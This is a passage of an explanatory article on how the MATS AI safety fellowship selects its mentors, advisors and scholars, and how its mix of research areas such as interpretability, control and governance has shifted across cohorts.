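# How MATS Selects Its Mentors and Research Streams

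## What MATS is and how it first chose mentors

MATS is a research fellowship in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. It pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months of full-time work, mostly in Berkeley, California, with a smaller group in London. The name used to stand for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars but now stands for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. An independent charity, MATS Research, runs the programme, which began in late 2021. In its call for applicants to the Winter 2027 cohort, MATS counted 631 alumni.

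MATS now calls its participants fellows, but for most of its history it called them scholars, and its writing on mentor selection usually uses the older word. Anyone aged 18 or over can apply, with or without experience in AI safety. A scholar receives $1,600 a week, or $19,200 for a twelve-week programme, and MATS covers travel, housing, office space and weekday meals.

A mentor is a researcher who supervises scholars on a project. Scholars can expect to meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages between meetings. A research manager on MATS's staff also follows their progress and helps when they get stuck. Many mentors work at AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and others work at non-profits such as Redwood Research. A stream consists of one mentor, or several who share a research agenda, and their scholars. MATS groups streams into seven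 broad tracks: empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building (starting new organisations and programmes).

After the main programme, scholars can apply for a six- or twelve-month extension, during which MATS funds them to continue their research. They need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement. About 80% of applicants get in.

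The programme has grown quickly. In its announcement *Summer 2026*, MATS described that summer's cohort as its largest so far, with 120 scholars and 100 mentors. It then added its first autumn cohort as part of a move from two cohorts a year to three. The autumn cohort finished on December 4, 2026, and the next cohort starts in January. MATS will open applications for Summer 2027 on December 17.

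Almost all of MATS's money comes from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, and Good Ventures, the foundation it works with most closely. The gifts listed in MATS's *Financial Transparency* add up to about $20.9 million in cash for 2025, compared with about $6.2 million for 2024. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures gave about $20.0 million of the 2025 total. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which was MATS's fiscal sponsor before 2024, gave $450,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $289,000. Ryan Kidd, MATS's chief executive and co-founder, has described the organisation as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" while asking other donors to pay for growth, at $40,800 for each additional scholar.

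### Why choosing mentors largely means choosing research

Each MATS stream is based on a mentor's agenda, so applicants can't apply to work on a research area that has no mentor. In the Winter 2027 process, applicants first pass a central evaluation and apply to the streams that interest them. Mentors then review the applications to their own streams, often with interviews and work tests, and rank the people they would like to supervise. A matching process combines the mentors' rankings with the applicants' own.

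Scholars still have some say over their projects, though how much depends on the stream. Among the streams MATS advertised for Autumn 2026, the mentors of one on defensive cybersecurity benchmarks said they would assign the project direction and let scholars decide on tactics. A biosecurity mentor offered scholars wide latitude, as long as the mentor agreed that the project was useful and viable. In Anthropic's stream, scholars listen to project pitches at the start, can pitch their own ideas, and try projects out for about a week before submitting their preferences. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor.

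MATS has called this structure a "chain of trust". Its staff choose advisors, the advisors choose mentors, the mentors choose scholars, and the scholars often choose their specific projects, but within an agenda that somebody else selected. The mentor's influence continues after the main programme, because the extension depends on the mentor's endorsement.

### How the executive chose mentors in Winter 2023-24

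MATS used to choose mentors in fewer steps. For the Winter 2023-24 cohort, its fifth, prospective mentors filled in a form to express their interest, and the MATS executive reviewed the forms and decided without advisors. The cohort had 63 scholars. MATS gave the number of mentors as 20 in one place and 23 in another. The better figure is 23, since it matches the seven returning and sixteen new mentors that MATS listed by name.

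MATS saw mentor selection as an optimisation problem. It wanted the set of mentors, and through them the scholars, that would in expectation most reduce catastrophic risk from AI. If V(S) is the value of a set of mentors S, then adding mentor m contributes V(S ∪ {m}) − V(S), which depends on who is already in S. A fourth mentor on a question probably adds less than the same person would add to a cohort with nobody working on it. A mentor whose results other streams need may add more. An executive that scored each applicant in isolation and accepted the highest scorers could therefore choose good mentors who together made a poor cohort.

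MATS therefore aimed for a "diverse portfolio of research bets". Nobody knows which approaches to AI safety will work. Some that look promising may prove unviable, and others may succeed only in combination with different work. A cohort spread over several agendas can still contribute something when one of them fails. The Winter 2023-24 mentors included Neel Nanda, who studies the computations inside language models, and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents. A discovery that made one of these lines of work hopeless would probably leave the other viable. But maintaining this diversity means that the executive at some point has to pass over a stronger candidate in a crowded area for a weaker one in an empty area, and the portfolio idea alone doesn't determine when to do so.

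MATS simplified the problem in two ways. First, it planned one cohort at a time, an approach it called "greedy", the computer science term for a procedure that takes the best next step without looking further ahead. MATS would therefore rarely save money for a later cohort if the same money could pay for another scholar now. It argued that the scholars who narrowly missed a place were generally quite talented, so an extra place had a high and fairly certain value. This is a good argument about how to spend money, but a weaker one about how to choose the mix of research, because a series of cohorts that each make sense alone could still produce an unbalanced field.

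MATS also chose mentors first and then admitted scholars to the mentors' specifications. Its main reason was that mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. MATS accepted 15% of the 429 applicants overall, but individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. The other reason was that the number of scholars MATS could afford depended on its funding, which depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about the mentors. Funders' opinions could therefore affect a cohort without any funder taking part in the selection.

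When the executive assessed a prospective mentor, it chiefly considered six heuristics:

1. How much would the research agenda, at the margin, reduce catastrophic risk from AI?
2. What did experts whom MATS trusted think of the person and the agenda?
3. How much "exploration value" did the agenda have? In particular, could it start a paradigm shift if the field turned out to need one?
4. How experienced was the person, both in research and in mentoring?
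5. What would the person do with the time if MATS did not support them?
6. How would support for this mentor and their scholars affect the ideas and talent in AI safety as a whole?

The question about exploration value helps unusual work. An agenda with a small chance of success may look weak on expected risk reduction, but it can be worth a few places if success would change how the whole field thinks. The question about experience favors established agendas, since the people with the longest records tend to work on them. MATS published no weights for the six questions, so an outsider could not have used them to predict which of two applicants would get in.

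MATS described the last two questions as systemic considerations and applied them to candidates it had already identified using the first four. They concern the difference that MATS's support would make. A professor with a steady supply of graduate students, or a team with a good hiring process, may offer excellent training but gain little from the programme. The difference also depends on how mentors would otherwise spend their time. In a MATS survey of its winter mentors, 74% of respondents said that mentoring had taken time from their projects outside MATS. Some said that they would otherwise have mentored for a different programme, in which case MATS had partly moved mentorship from one programme to another.

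The question about the wider field reflected MATS's concern about its own size. MATS estimated that its programme had about 60 scholars and the whole field about 500 technical researchers, so a single cohort equalled roughly 12% of the field. MATS feared that if too many mentors in a cohort pursued one style of research, it might unintentionally shift the makeup of the field. The comparison is rough, because not all scholars stay in AI safety and some were already working in it before they came. But MATS ran more than one cohort a year, and repeated tilts in the same direction would add up.

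### Sharing out the scholar places

The research portfolio depended on how many scholars each mentor had as well as on which mentors MATS accepted. A mentor with eight scholars affects a cohort's research far more than a mentor with one. For the Winter 2023-24 programme, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $732,631 to AI Safety Support, which offered scholars their stipends. It also recommended two grants totalling $2,641,368 to BERI for its part in MATS. MATS still could not admit as many scholars that winter as its mentors wanted, even though it had already cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which made room for about 18 more people.

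Each mentor had named a maximum number of scholars, and the executive allocated places according to the value of giving a particular mentor one more. MATS explained that an experienced mentor might receive four scholars before a less experienced one received any, but that a new mentor's first scholar might be more valuable than an experienced mentor's eighth.

An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose an experienced mentor's first scholar is worth 10 units, and the next seven are worth 9, 8, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 because the mentor has less attention for each one. Suppose a new mentor's first scholar is worth 6. An executive that always gives the next place to the mentor who would use it best will give the first four places to the experienced mentor, the fifth to the new mentor, and the sixth to the experienced mentor. If the money runs out after four places, the new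 mentor gets no scholars.

MATS's survey of mentors gives the declining values some support. In it, 95% of mentors said an additional scholar would have taken time from their own projects, and 20% said it would have taken time from their other scholars. Most mentors received fewer scholars than their stated maximum, although some reached it and two went over. MATS did not say how the executive estimated the value of a marginal scholar, and the estimates must have rested largely on judgement.

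### The changes MATS announced

After the winter programme, MATS said it would set up an advisory board for mentor selection, made up of senior people in AI safety who knew the field well and could judge which research agendas deserved priority. It expected the board to improve its decisions and make it accountable to a wider group than its own executive. Expert opinion had already been one of the six heuristics, but the executive had decided whom to ask and how much weight to give the answers. MATS later added that it relied on outsiders partly because its staff are not experts in every branch of AI safety. By Winter 2024-25, twelve advisors were rating applicants.

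MATS also announced a different mix of research. It judged that mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of computations inside AI models, had taken too large a share of the winter cohort, where it featured in 37% of the scholars' talks. Interest in the subject was still strong among prospective scholars and mentors, so reducing its share meant turning away people who wanted to do this work. MATS instead wanted more work on evaluations, which test what models can do and how they tend to behave; scalable oversight, or ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people struggle to check; and control, or ways to limit the harm a system could do if its goals were wrong.

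MATS also planned to support more governance research. It had concentrated on technical research, apart from occasional projects for policymakers such as demonstrations of dangerous model capabilities. It now thought that governance research needed more mentorship programmes and that it was well placed to provide one, especially for technical questions in governance. It planned to have at least two technical governance mentors in Summer 2024, and the results would influence whether it continued. MATS announced this new balance together with its plan for an advisory board, so the staff had set a direction for the portfolio before the board existed.

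## How advisors' ratings decide who becomes a mentor

For the Winter 2024-25 cohort, 87 researchers applied to be mentors. The application form asked how many scholars they expected to accept on average, and their answers added up to about 223. MATS expected to have 80 places, too few to give every applicant even one scholar.

In January 2025 MATS published an account of how it had chosen among mentor applicants. Its main author was Daniel Filan, a senior research manager who ran mentor selection at the time. MATS wanted the new process to base decisions on expert opinion about research directions, include experts from across the field, including governance and security, and use whatever its staff and the advisors knew about how well each applicant mentors. The executive, which had previously judged the applications itself, now left most of the rating to outsiders.

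### Who the advisors were

MATS staff started with a list of about 100 possible advisors and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. These 12 came from AI safety non-profits, the safety teams of large AI companies, policy think-tanks and grantmakers. Most listed several specialities. Six worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), six on interpretability (research into what happens inside AI models), and five on evaluations. Five worked on governance, national security or information security, and three on scalable oversight. Three worked on cooperative AI, value alignment or agent foundations (the mathematical theory of agents), but only one of these three listed agent foundations.

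At least three advisors reviewed every application except one that arrived late, so any other applicant with an agenda in agent foundations must have received at least two ratings from advisors who didn't list that as their subject.

Kidd explained the reasoning behind the committee on the podcast Into AI Safety in February 2026. For an early cohort, he had mostly picked researchers whose writing had influenced him or who worked around the same office. This later seemed to him an arbitrary way to influence a field's future, particularly when the field is young and the first research directions to attract people can have lasting effects. He generally trusted the wisdom of crowds, but wanted a crowd that had thought about AI safety for a long time, the field's equivalent of top forecasters.

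MATS extends this deference to the next step in the chain of trust, choosing scholars. The advisors may not know how to pick individual scholars, so the mentors choose them, with some input from MATS.

Any mistake in choosing the advisors can therefore affect the rest of the selection process. Staff wrote and shortened the list of potential advisors, and 18 of the 30 people they invited were unavailable. The busiest researchers may have different opinions from those who had time to help. MATS acknowledged that its sample of advisors might have "lingering biases" and tried to correct for them later in the process.

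### What the advisors recorded

Advisors mostly rated applicants whose work they knew something about. For each one, they could record:

- an overall rating from 1 to 10
- the minimum number of scholars the applicant should have
- the ideal number of scholars
- their confidence in the rating
- any conflict of interest

Advisors could also write notes, and not all of them filled in every field. The median applicant received four reviews. If the mean was also about four, the twelve advisors produced roughly 350 ratings, or about 29 each.

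The overall rating covered both research and supervision, so an advisor might give a 6 to someone with an excellent agenda who neglects students, and also to a careful supervisor with a dull agenda. For returning mentors, MATS also had ratings from their former scholars and its own research managers. It had no such ratings for first-time mentors, so it depended more on what the advisors happened to know about them.

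### How ratings became decisions

MATS generally accepted applicants with an average rating of 7 or higher. It also accepted some rated between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly to correct for the advisors' possible biases. It paid special attention to specialists' ratings in certain neglected research areas and read the advisors' notes in close cases. MATS chose the cut-offs partly based on its 80 places, so it could have set them lower if it had had more places.

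MATS considered advisors' confidence and conflicts of interest when it looked at the average ratings, but its post gives no weighting formula. The weights could change who gets in. In an invented example, four advisors give one applicant 8, 7, 7 and 6, which average 7.0, and the applicant gets in. Another applicant receives 9, 8, 4 and 4, which average 6.25, so the staff decide. Suppose the two advisors who gave the high ratings know the subject well and are confident, while the other two are guessing. If MATS counts each confident rating three times, the average becomes (27 + 24 + 4 + 4) / 8, or about 7.4, and the second applicant gets in too.

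Plain averaging puts agendas that divide experts at a disadvantage. Ratings of 7, 6, 6 and 6 also average 6.25, although nobody was enthusiastic about that applicant or had serious doubts. An agenda that could change the field will often look brilliant to some experts and hopeless to others, so MATS may prefer the applicant with the 9 and the two 4s if it wants a few long shots in its portfolio.

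The diversity picks and the attention to specialists partly correct for this. Staff can choose a divisive applicant whose average falls between 5 and 7, and in a neglected area they can give more weight to the people who understand the work. But someone with ratings of 9, 4, 3 and 3 averages 4.75, below the range from which MATS said it chose diversity picks. Enthusiastic advisors can also be wrong, since specialists may overrate their own subject, and an outsider who gives a 4 may have noticed a flaw that the specialists have learned to ignore.

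With so few ratings per applicant, chance also matters. Suppose independent ratings of the same person have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The average of four ratings then has a standard error of 0.75, which is as large as the gap between the two applicants in the example. Some advisors are probably also harsher than others, and a different set of advisors rated each applicant. MATS described no adjustment for this. These problems make a sharp cutoff at 7 hard to defend and are a good reason to let staff use their judgement within a range of scores.

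### Scholar numbers, a late exception and the waiting list

After accepting a mentor, MATS decided how many scholars to offer them based on the advisors' ratings and the numbers they recommended. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from scholars and research managers.

MATS then departed from its plan in two ways. First, it accepted a person who expressed interest after the date by which it had expected to settle the number of mentors, because that person was very prominent in the field. This was probably the late applicant whom only one advisor reviewed. The decision may well have been sound, since a prominent researcher has usually impressed many experts already. But it relied on reputation much more than the other decisions did, and an unknown researcher who applied equally late could hardly have expected the same exception.

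The other change came when some mentors took fewer scholars than MATS had offered them. MATS gave some of the spare places to other mentors, based on their average ratings, how many scholars the advisors had recommended for them and how many they wanted. It also accepted more mentors from its waiting list, again considering average ratings and research diversity. The cohort ended up with 77 scholars, slightly short of full.

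### The dispute over anonymous advisors

MATS said it published the process so that potential funders and collaborators could trust it. The post gave the advisors' fields and types of employer but not their names, because MATS thought advisors would rate people more honestly if they didn't have to fear public pressure.

A commenter on the post objected that outsiders learn very little from these totals, such as how many advisors have worked at a large AI company or are interested in control. The commenter wanted MATS to be more specific or, ideally, to name the advisors, so that identifiable people would be accountable.

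Kidd replied that MATS had promised not to reveal the advisors' identities without their consent. He compared this to anonymous peer review, in which referees can give a genuine assessment without fear of reprisals. He argued that the integrity of the process depends on the editors, as it does at most academic journals, and that the MATS team and its primary funders filled that role. He acknowledged that a list of names without the ratings might satisfy the public while still protecting the advisors, and said MATS would explore the idea with them.

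The commenter agreed that the trade-off was messy but still thought the totals gave outsiders too little evidence to audit the chain of trust. MATS could let advisors choose whether to be named publicly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of MATS's donors, had named only a minority of the people who recommend its grants, and the commenter thought even this had helped. The commenter also disputed the comparison with journals, saying that for most of the history of science, peer review was not anonymous and journals relied more often on editors and named references. Anonymous review is recent and, in the commenter's opinion, has not worked especially well.

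The comment offered no evidence for that verdict, and the comparison with a journal has other weaknesses. A journal's readers can judge the papers it accepts for themselves. Outsiders can read a MATS mentor's published research, but they can't see the mentor's application or compare it with the ones MATS rejected. Journal editors can also overrule a referee using their own knowledge of the subject, which MATS's staff can't always do.

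The funders are not a fully independent check either. On Into AI Safety, Kidd said he had tried to work out how Coefficient Giving made its funding decisions and then build something better. The committee he assembled included the top experts whom the funder already consulted or would consult. The host, Jacob Haimes, worried that MATS was choosing mentors to please its funder. Kidd disagreed, saying that MATS had not consulted Coefficient Giving about mentor selection for at least two and a half years and that other funders had been more particular about the research they wanted to support. His answer addresses the worry that the funder gives instructions, but if MATS and its largest funder listen to many of the same people, the funder is less likely to notice a mistake those people share.

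MATS later named ten of the twelve advisors: Neel Nanda, Buck Shlegeris, Ethan Perez, Marius Hobbhahn, Lee Sharkey, Adam Gleave, Lewis Hammond, Lawrence Chan, Michael Aird and Alex Lawsen. The other two asked not to be named. All ten also advised on the Summer 2025 cohort, together with Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Ben Garfinkel, Caspar Oesterheld, Jesse Clifton and Nate Thomas.

This was close to what the commenter had asked for. Outsiders can now look up the advisors' work and decide whether the group leans in some direction. They still can't see which advisors rated which applicants, or what ratings they gave, so they can't judge the committee's decisions. The advisors keep most of the protection MATS wanted for them, because a rejected applicant can't tell which of them gave a low rating.

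### Advisors who are also mentors

Perez, Shlegeris and Nanda rated applicants for the Winter 2024-25 cohort, and MATS also listed them as mentors for that cohort. In a January 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd named all three among MATS's mentors, along with Sharkey and Hobbhahn.

MATS required advisors to report their conflicts of interest and relied on those reports. It ignored any rating that advisors gave themselves. MATS said it took conflicts into account, but did not say whether it removed ratings that advisors gave to colleagues, co-authors or former scholars, or only gave them less weight.

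Advisors who are also mentors compete for scholars with the applicants they rate. MATS had a limited number of places, so a low rating for one applicant could leave more scholars for everyone else, including the advisor. There is no evidence that anyone took advantage of this. An advisor may also sincerely believe that their own approach is best and so rate similar work highly and rival work poorly, which a disclosure rule can't do much to prevent.

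A stricter rule would also have drawbacks. If the invented applicant with ratings of 9, 8, 4 and 4 had received the 9 from a close colleague, removing it would lower the average from 6.25 to 5.3. Removing the 8 for the same reason would leave only the two 4s. In a small research area, the people who understand an agenda best have often worked with the person behind it, so strict exclusions would hurt small areas most. If MATS had barred mentors from the committee, it would have lost at least three of its twelve advisors, who knew the work of mentoring firsthand.

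### More applicants and a larger committee

MATS expected to use nearly the same process for Summer 2025, for which it received 115 mentor applications and ended up with 57 mentors. Competition became much tougher after that, as the table shows. The percentages for Winter 2024-25 and Summer 2025 are mentors divided by applicants, so they are approximate if some people applied as a team.

| Cohort | Mentor applicants | Mentors accepted | Acceptance rate |
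|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | – | – | 100% |
| Winter 2024-25 | 87 | 38 | 44% |
| Summer 2025 | 115 | 57 | 50% |
| Winter 2026 | – | – | 27% |
| Summer 2026 | 275 | – | about 20% |

The figures for Summer 2026 come from Kidd's interview with Into AI Safety. They are hard to reconcile with the 100 mentors whom MATS later counted in that cohort, since 20% of 275 is only 55. MATS may have added mentors after the interview, or counted each mentor in streams that had submitted a single application. Applications probably rose partly because of a change in recruitment. In January 2026, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS had just held its first open round for mentors. He also said that in the previous two or three years he had given other programmes the names of perhaps 100 to 150 good applicants whom MATS couldn't take.

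The committee also grew. Kidd put it at 20 to 40 people in January 2026, and 30 of them reviewed the Summer 2026 applications. If each applicant still received about four reviews, each advisor would have written about 37 on average, more than in Winter 2024-25.

By then MATS had also replaced the cut-offs at 5 and 7 with a ranking. It accepted roughly the top 10% of applicants outright and rejected the bottom 40%. Staff decided on everyone in between, and about half of the accepted mentors came from this middle group. For returning mentors, staff looked at the ratings from scholars and research managers. For new ones, they listed research agendas they thought deserved a boost, accepted some mentors to cover them, and filled the remaining places on merit.

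Kidd has called the committee's feedback the primary influence on which research areas MATS supports, and the advisors do decide who has a chance at all. But about 137 of the 275 applicants were in the middle group, and by Kidd's figures the staff accepted only about one in five of them. For this group, the choice of advisors mattered less than the staff's own idea of a good portfolio. Filan has since left MATS, and Juan Gil now runs mentor selection.

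### Central screening of scholars

MATS has also taken a larger part in choosing scholars. For Summer 2025, it still told applicants that each mentor would review their application independently. It added some central review for the next cohort and moved to full central screening in Summer 2026. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of application data from five cohorts, describes that screening. About 2,200 people applied. A language model first removed those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard, then scored the others' materials against set criteria. For empirical research, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. About 600 people then applied to streams, where mentors ranked them, and around 120 received offers.

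Most mentors now choose from a group that MATS has narrowed to about a quarter of the applicants. Nanda kept a separate process and sets applicants a ten-hour research task. For the Winter 2027 cohort, MATS gives applicants to the empirical track standardised tests of research taste and technical skill before they apply to streams. Applicants to other tracks do not take these tests.

Central screening saves mentors time, but it works only if the screen measures something that matters. In three earlier cohorts, a standard coding test predicted fairly well who would get in, but its scores barely correlated with how mentors later rated the scholars' work. This may be partly because only people who got in were rated, and most of them had probably done well on the test. *MATS fellow selection* still recommended that MATS drop the test or give it less weight.

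There is little evidence yet on whether central review brings in better scholars. *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, part of the same analysis, reports that mentors rated scholars an average of 7.3 out of 10 in Winter 2024-25 and 7.2 in Summer 2025, when streams did all the reviewing. The average was 7.5 in the next cohort, the first with some central review. The share of scholars rated at least 8 went from 33% to 25% and then to 40%. The analysis found no clear jump in quality. The 40% is encouraging, but the share had already moved by eight points between two cohorts with the same method, and mentors had not yet rated the first cohort that MATS screened centrally from the start.

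## Which research areas the process selected

MATS sorted the Winter 2024-25 mentors into five tracks: oversight and control, evaluations, interpretability, governance, and agency. "Agency" is MATS's term for research on how ideal agents behave, how they interact, and how one agent can be aligned with another. This track covered cooperative AI, agent foundations, value learning (how a system could learn what people want), and shard theory, which treats a trained system's values as many separate drives that are active in different situations. MATS warned that the tracks are coarse and don't describe every mentor's work well.

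| Track | Applicants | Mentors accepted | Acceptance rate | Scholars | Scholars per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |
| Total | 86 | 38 | 44% | 77 | 2.0 |

The applicants in the table add up to 86, although 87 people applied. MATS didn't explain the difference, which is too small to affect the overall pattern.

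Interpretability attracted the most applicants and had the lowest acceptance rate, making up 28% of applicants but only 18% of mentors. Its share rose to 23% among scholars because its seven mentors had more scholars each than mentors in any other track. Governance made up 17% of applicants and 16% of mentors but only 10% of scholars. If every mentor had received the cohort's average of two scholars, interpretability would have had about 14 scholars instead of 18, and governance about 12 instead of 8. The share for oversight and control rose at both steps, from 21% of applicants to 29% of mentors and 31% of scholars.

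MATS accepted 29% of interpretability applicants and 50% of other applicants. With so few applicants, chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten even if an applicant's track made no difference.

The figures also don't show why interpretability applicants did worse. The advisors may have given them lower ratings. Staff may have passed over those with middling ratings, since another interpretability mentor would have added little variety and MATS had already decided to reduce the area's share. Or the applicants may have been weaker, perhaps because a popular subject attracts more people with little experience. MATS published no ratings by track and didn't identify its diversity picks, so outsiders can't tell which of these explanations apply. The advisors' unfamiliarity with the subject is an unlikely explanation, because half of the twelve worked on interpretability.

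The differences in scholar numbers are just as hard to explain. Governance mentors may have asked for few scholars, or the advisors may have recommended few. Some mentors also took fewer scholars than MATS offered, but MATS didn't say which tracks those mentors were in.

### Larger streams

The median scholar in Winter 2024-25 was in a stream of three scholars, up from two in Summer 2024, when fewer mentors had between three and five scholars. This median is higher than the average of two scholars per mentor because it counts each stream once for every scholar in it, so a stream of five counts five times.

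The average mentor had slightly more scholars in Summer 2024 than in the following winter. MATS had about 90 scholars and 40 mentors that summer, or 2.25 scholars per mentor. Some of the larger streams may belong to co-mentors, whom MATS counted as one mentor when it measured stream size. The winter figures were also provisional and a little too high, because MATS had credited some co-mentors with more scholars between them than they had accepted.

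Later cohorts had far more mentors per scholar. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 scholars and 57 mentors, or about 1.7 scholars per mentor, and the ratio fell to 1.2 in Summer 2026. That summer, MATS grouped many mentors into a "megastream" with a single application, where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations could pitch projects for scholars to choose from. Some of those researchers would have ended up with several scholars and others with none, so the number of mentors in an area had become a poor guide to how many scholars worked on it.

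### How the mix changed between cohorts

MATS has described its research mix using several units, which can make changes look larger or smaller than they were. For Summer 2023, it counted final projects, about a third of which involved evaluations or demonstrations of what models can do and a fifth of which involved mechanistic interpretability. For Winter 2023-24, it counted talks. Interpretability of some kind featured in 52% of talks, including the 37% of talks that featured mechanistic interpretability.

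Kidd also broke down the Winter 2023-24 cohort by scholar in a comment on MATS's retrospective, allowing a direct comparison with the following winter.

| Cohort | Unit | Interpretability | Evaluations | Oversight and control | Agency | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023-24 | Scholars | 44% | 18% | 17% | 8% (agent foundations only) | – |
| Winter 2024-25 | Scholars | 23% | 22% | 31% | 13% | 10% |
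| Winter 2024-25 | Mentors | 18% | 21% | 29% | 16% | 16% |
| Current cohort in January 2026 | Not stated | 26% | 27% | 18% | 12% | 10% |

The share of scholars working on interpretability roughly halved in a year, while the share working on oversight and control nearly doubled. MATS had announced that it wanted both changes. The number of interpretability scholars also fell, from about 28 to 18, even though the cohort grew.

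Mentor selection probably explains only part of the drop in interpretability's share of scholars from 44% to 23%. If MATS had accepted the same proportion of applicants from every track, and mentors in each track had kept the same average number of scholars, about a third of scholars would have worked on interpretability. By that rough estimate, mentor selection accounts for about half of the drop. The rest could have come from a more varied group of applicants or from changes in how MATS allocated scholar places.

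The figures in the last row come from Kidd's January 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, in which he also put security at about 9%. The shares add up to 102%, probably because he rounded. The host had asked about mentors, but Kidd didn't say what he was counting. His figures for governance and agency are much closer to the earlier shares of scholars than to those of mentors, so he may have been counting scholars.

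Whether he was counting scholars or mentors, oversight and control had shrunk from around 30% to 18%. Interpretability had grown again, by three percentage points if he meant scholars and eight if he meant mentors. Some of the decline in oversight and control may reflect a change in labels, since security had no separate track in Winter 2024-25.

### Why governance stayed small

Kidd said in the same interview that governance's share had varied by only a few percent over two years. He said the selection committee had historically rated governance researchers relatively low, even though many of its members work on governance. In his opinion, governance research is harder to do well, because it's often less obvious what anyone could act on, and many more technical directions could make a large difference.

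Kidd also pointed out that governance researchers already have other programmes, such as those run by GovAI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, RAND and Horizon. Berkeley is a centre of technical research, and he considers MATS the biggest and best programme for technical AI safety. In governance, he said, there has always been a bigger programme, so MATS has seen no need to give governance more weight than the committee does.

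The Winter 2024-25 figures only partly fit this explanation. MATS accepted 40% of governance applicants, close to the 44% for the whole cohort. If their ratings were low that year too, diversity picks may have raised their acceptance rate. Kidd mentioned that MATS also sets some minimum requirements to keep its research broad. Governance had a small share of scholars mainly because each of its mentors had so few.

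MATS once struggled to find governance mentors. Kidd wrote in comments on the Winter 2023-24 retrospective that MATS had approached seven governance and strategy researchers for Summer 2023, and only one was interested. It approached 25 more before the Summer 2024 and Winter 2024-25 cohorts and asked them to tell their networks, which brought in seven expressions of interest. MATS had four governance mentors for Summer 2024, or six counting two who mainly worked on value alignment.

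At the time, Kidd called the number of available mentors a limiting constraint. He thought the other fellowships were already using much of the talent, and that some governance researchers might not want to be associated with the alignment community or the Berkeley scene around it. But 15 governance researchers applied to mentor in Winter 2024-25, and MATS accepted only six. The shortage of willing mentors had eased, so the committee's ratings and the number of places mattered more.

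### Tracks based on the type of work

By January 2026 MATS had reorganised its tracks. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that they were now divided by the type of work and the type of person who does it, instead of by theories of how research could reduce risk. Applicants for Summer 2026 could choose empirical research, theory, policy and strategy, technical governance, or compute infrastructure, which included tracking AI chips and physically protecting powerful systems.

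MATS changed the tracks again for Autumn 2026, when it adopted the present seven. The two new areas are founding and field-building, which isn't a research area in the usual sense, and biosecurity. The biosecurity track responds to AI tools that could make biological weapons easier to develop. MATS wants biosecurity projects to have a realistic chance of making a difference within 6 to 12 months. They include detecting new pathogens, screening orders for synthetic DNA, designing protective equipment and analysing policy.

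The reorganisation makes sense for admissions because somebody good at running experiments on language models might suit both an interpretability stream and a control stream, and can now reach both through one track. But mentors in the old research areas still prefer somewhat different people. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* examined which applicants the empirical streams ranked in Summer 2026. Mathematical skill strongly predicted whether interpretability streams would rank someone, but it mattered little to evaluation or control streams. Software engineering skill mattered most to the control streams.

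The new tracks hide the most important changes in the balance of research. MATS defines the empirical track by its methods and includes interpretability, control, oversight and evaluations in it. If half of the interpretability scholars switched to control, the track would stay the same size. The three old tracks for these four areas had 59 of the 77 scholars in Winter 2024-25.

The old areas are also spread over several new tracks. In Autumn 2026, MATS's theory track included Lee Sharkey's stream on reverse-engineering neural networks, along with agent foundations and research into whether AI systems could have moral status. Some biosecurity mentors use interpretability to study biological AI models. MATS's *Policy and Governance* lists evaluations among the mechanisms that some governance streams study.

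The Summer 2026 analysis does sort empirical streams by the older areas. Of 34 streams, it put 13 in control and oversight, 11 in evaluations of dangerous capabilities, 8 in interpretability, 2 in security and 1 in a miscellaneous group. These add up to 35 because Team Shard counts under both interpretability and control. The analysis left out Neel Nanda's interpretability stream and three streams that had dropped out. Some of the sorting was a judgement call, such as putting a stream on biological risk, security and safeguards under capability evaluations.

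Figures for scholars by track are also hard to use. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that 107 of the 126 people who received offers for Summer 2026 had chosen the empirical track. But applicants could choose several tracks, and 36 of those with offers had chosen theory. The figures show which tracks interested the successful applicants, so some of the 107 may have joined a stream in another track.

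For Winter 2027, MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 34 streams in the empirical research track, 11 in policy and governance, 9 in biosecurity, 6 in theory, 6 in founding and field-building, 4 in strategy and forecasting, and 4 in systems security. These 74 listings cover 56 different streams, because 17 streams appear in more than one track. Seven of the nine biosecurity streams also appear under empirical research, as do four of the six theory streams.

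Policy and governance includes 11 of the 56 streams, or about 20%, twice the share that Kidd gave for governance in January. This doesn't mean that governance has doubled, because three of the 11 also appear in other tracks, and Anthropic's stream, with its many mentors, counts the same as a stream with one mentor and one scholar.

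## Does the mix of research match what the field needs?

People who disagree about MATS's choices often mean different things by "what AI safety needs." They may mean the people employers want to hire, the research experts rate most highly, the research too few people are doing, or the research that would still help if today's main approaches failed. Each definition would lead MATS to choose a different cohort.

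If MATS followed hiring demand, it would mainly support experiments on agendas that established teams already pursue, because those teams have the jobs. If it followed expert opinion alone, it would accept the mentors its advisors rated highest, and governance, which they have tended to rate low, would probably get even fewer places.

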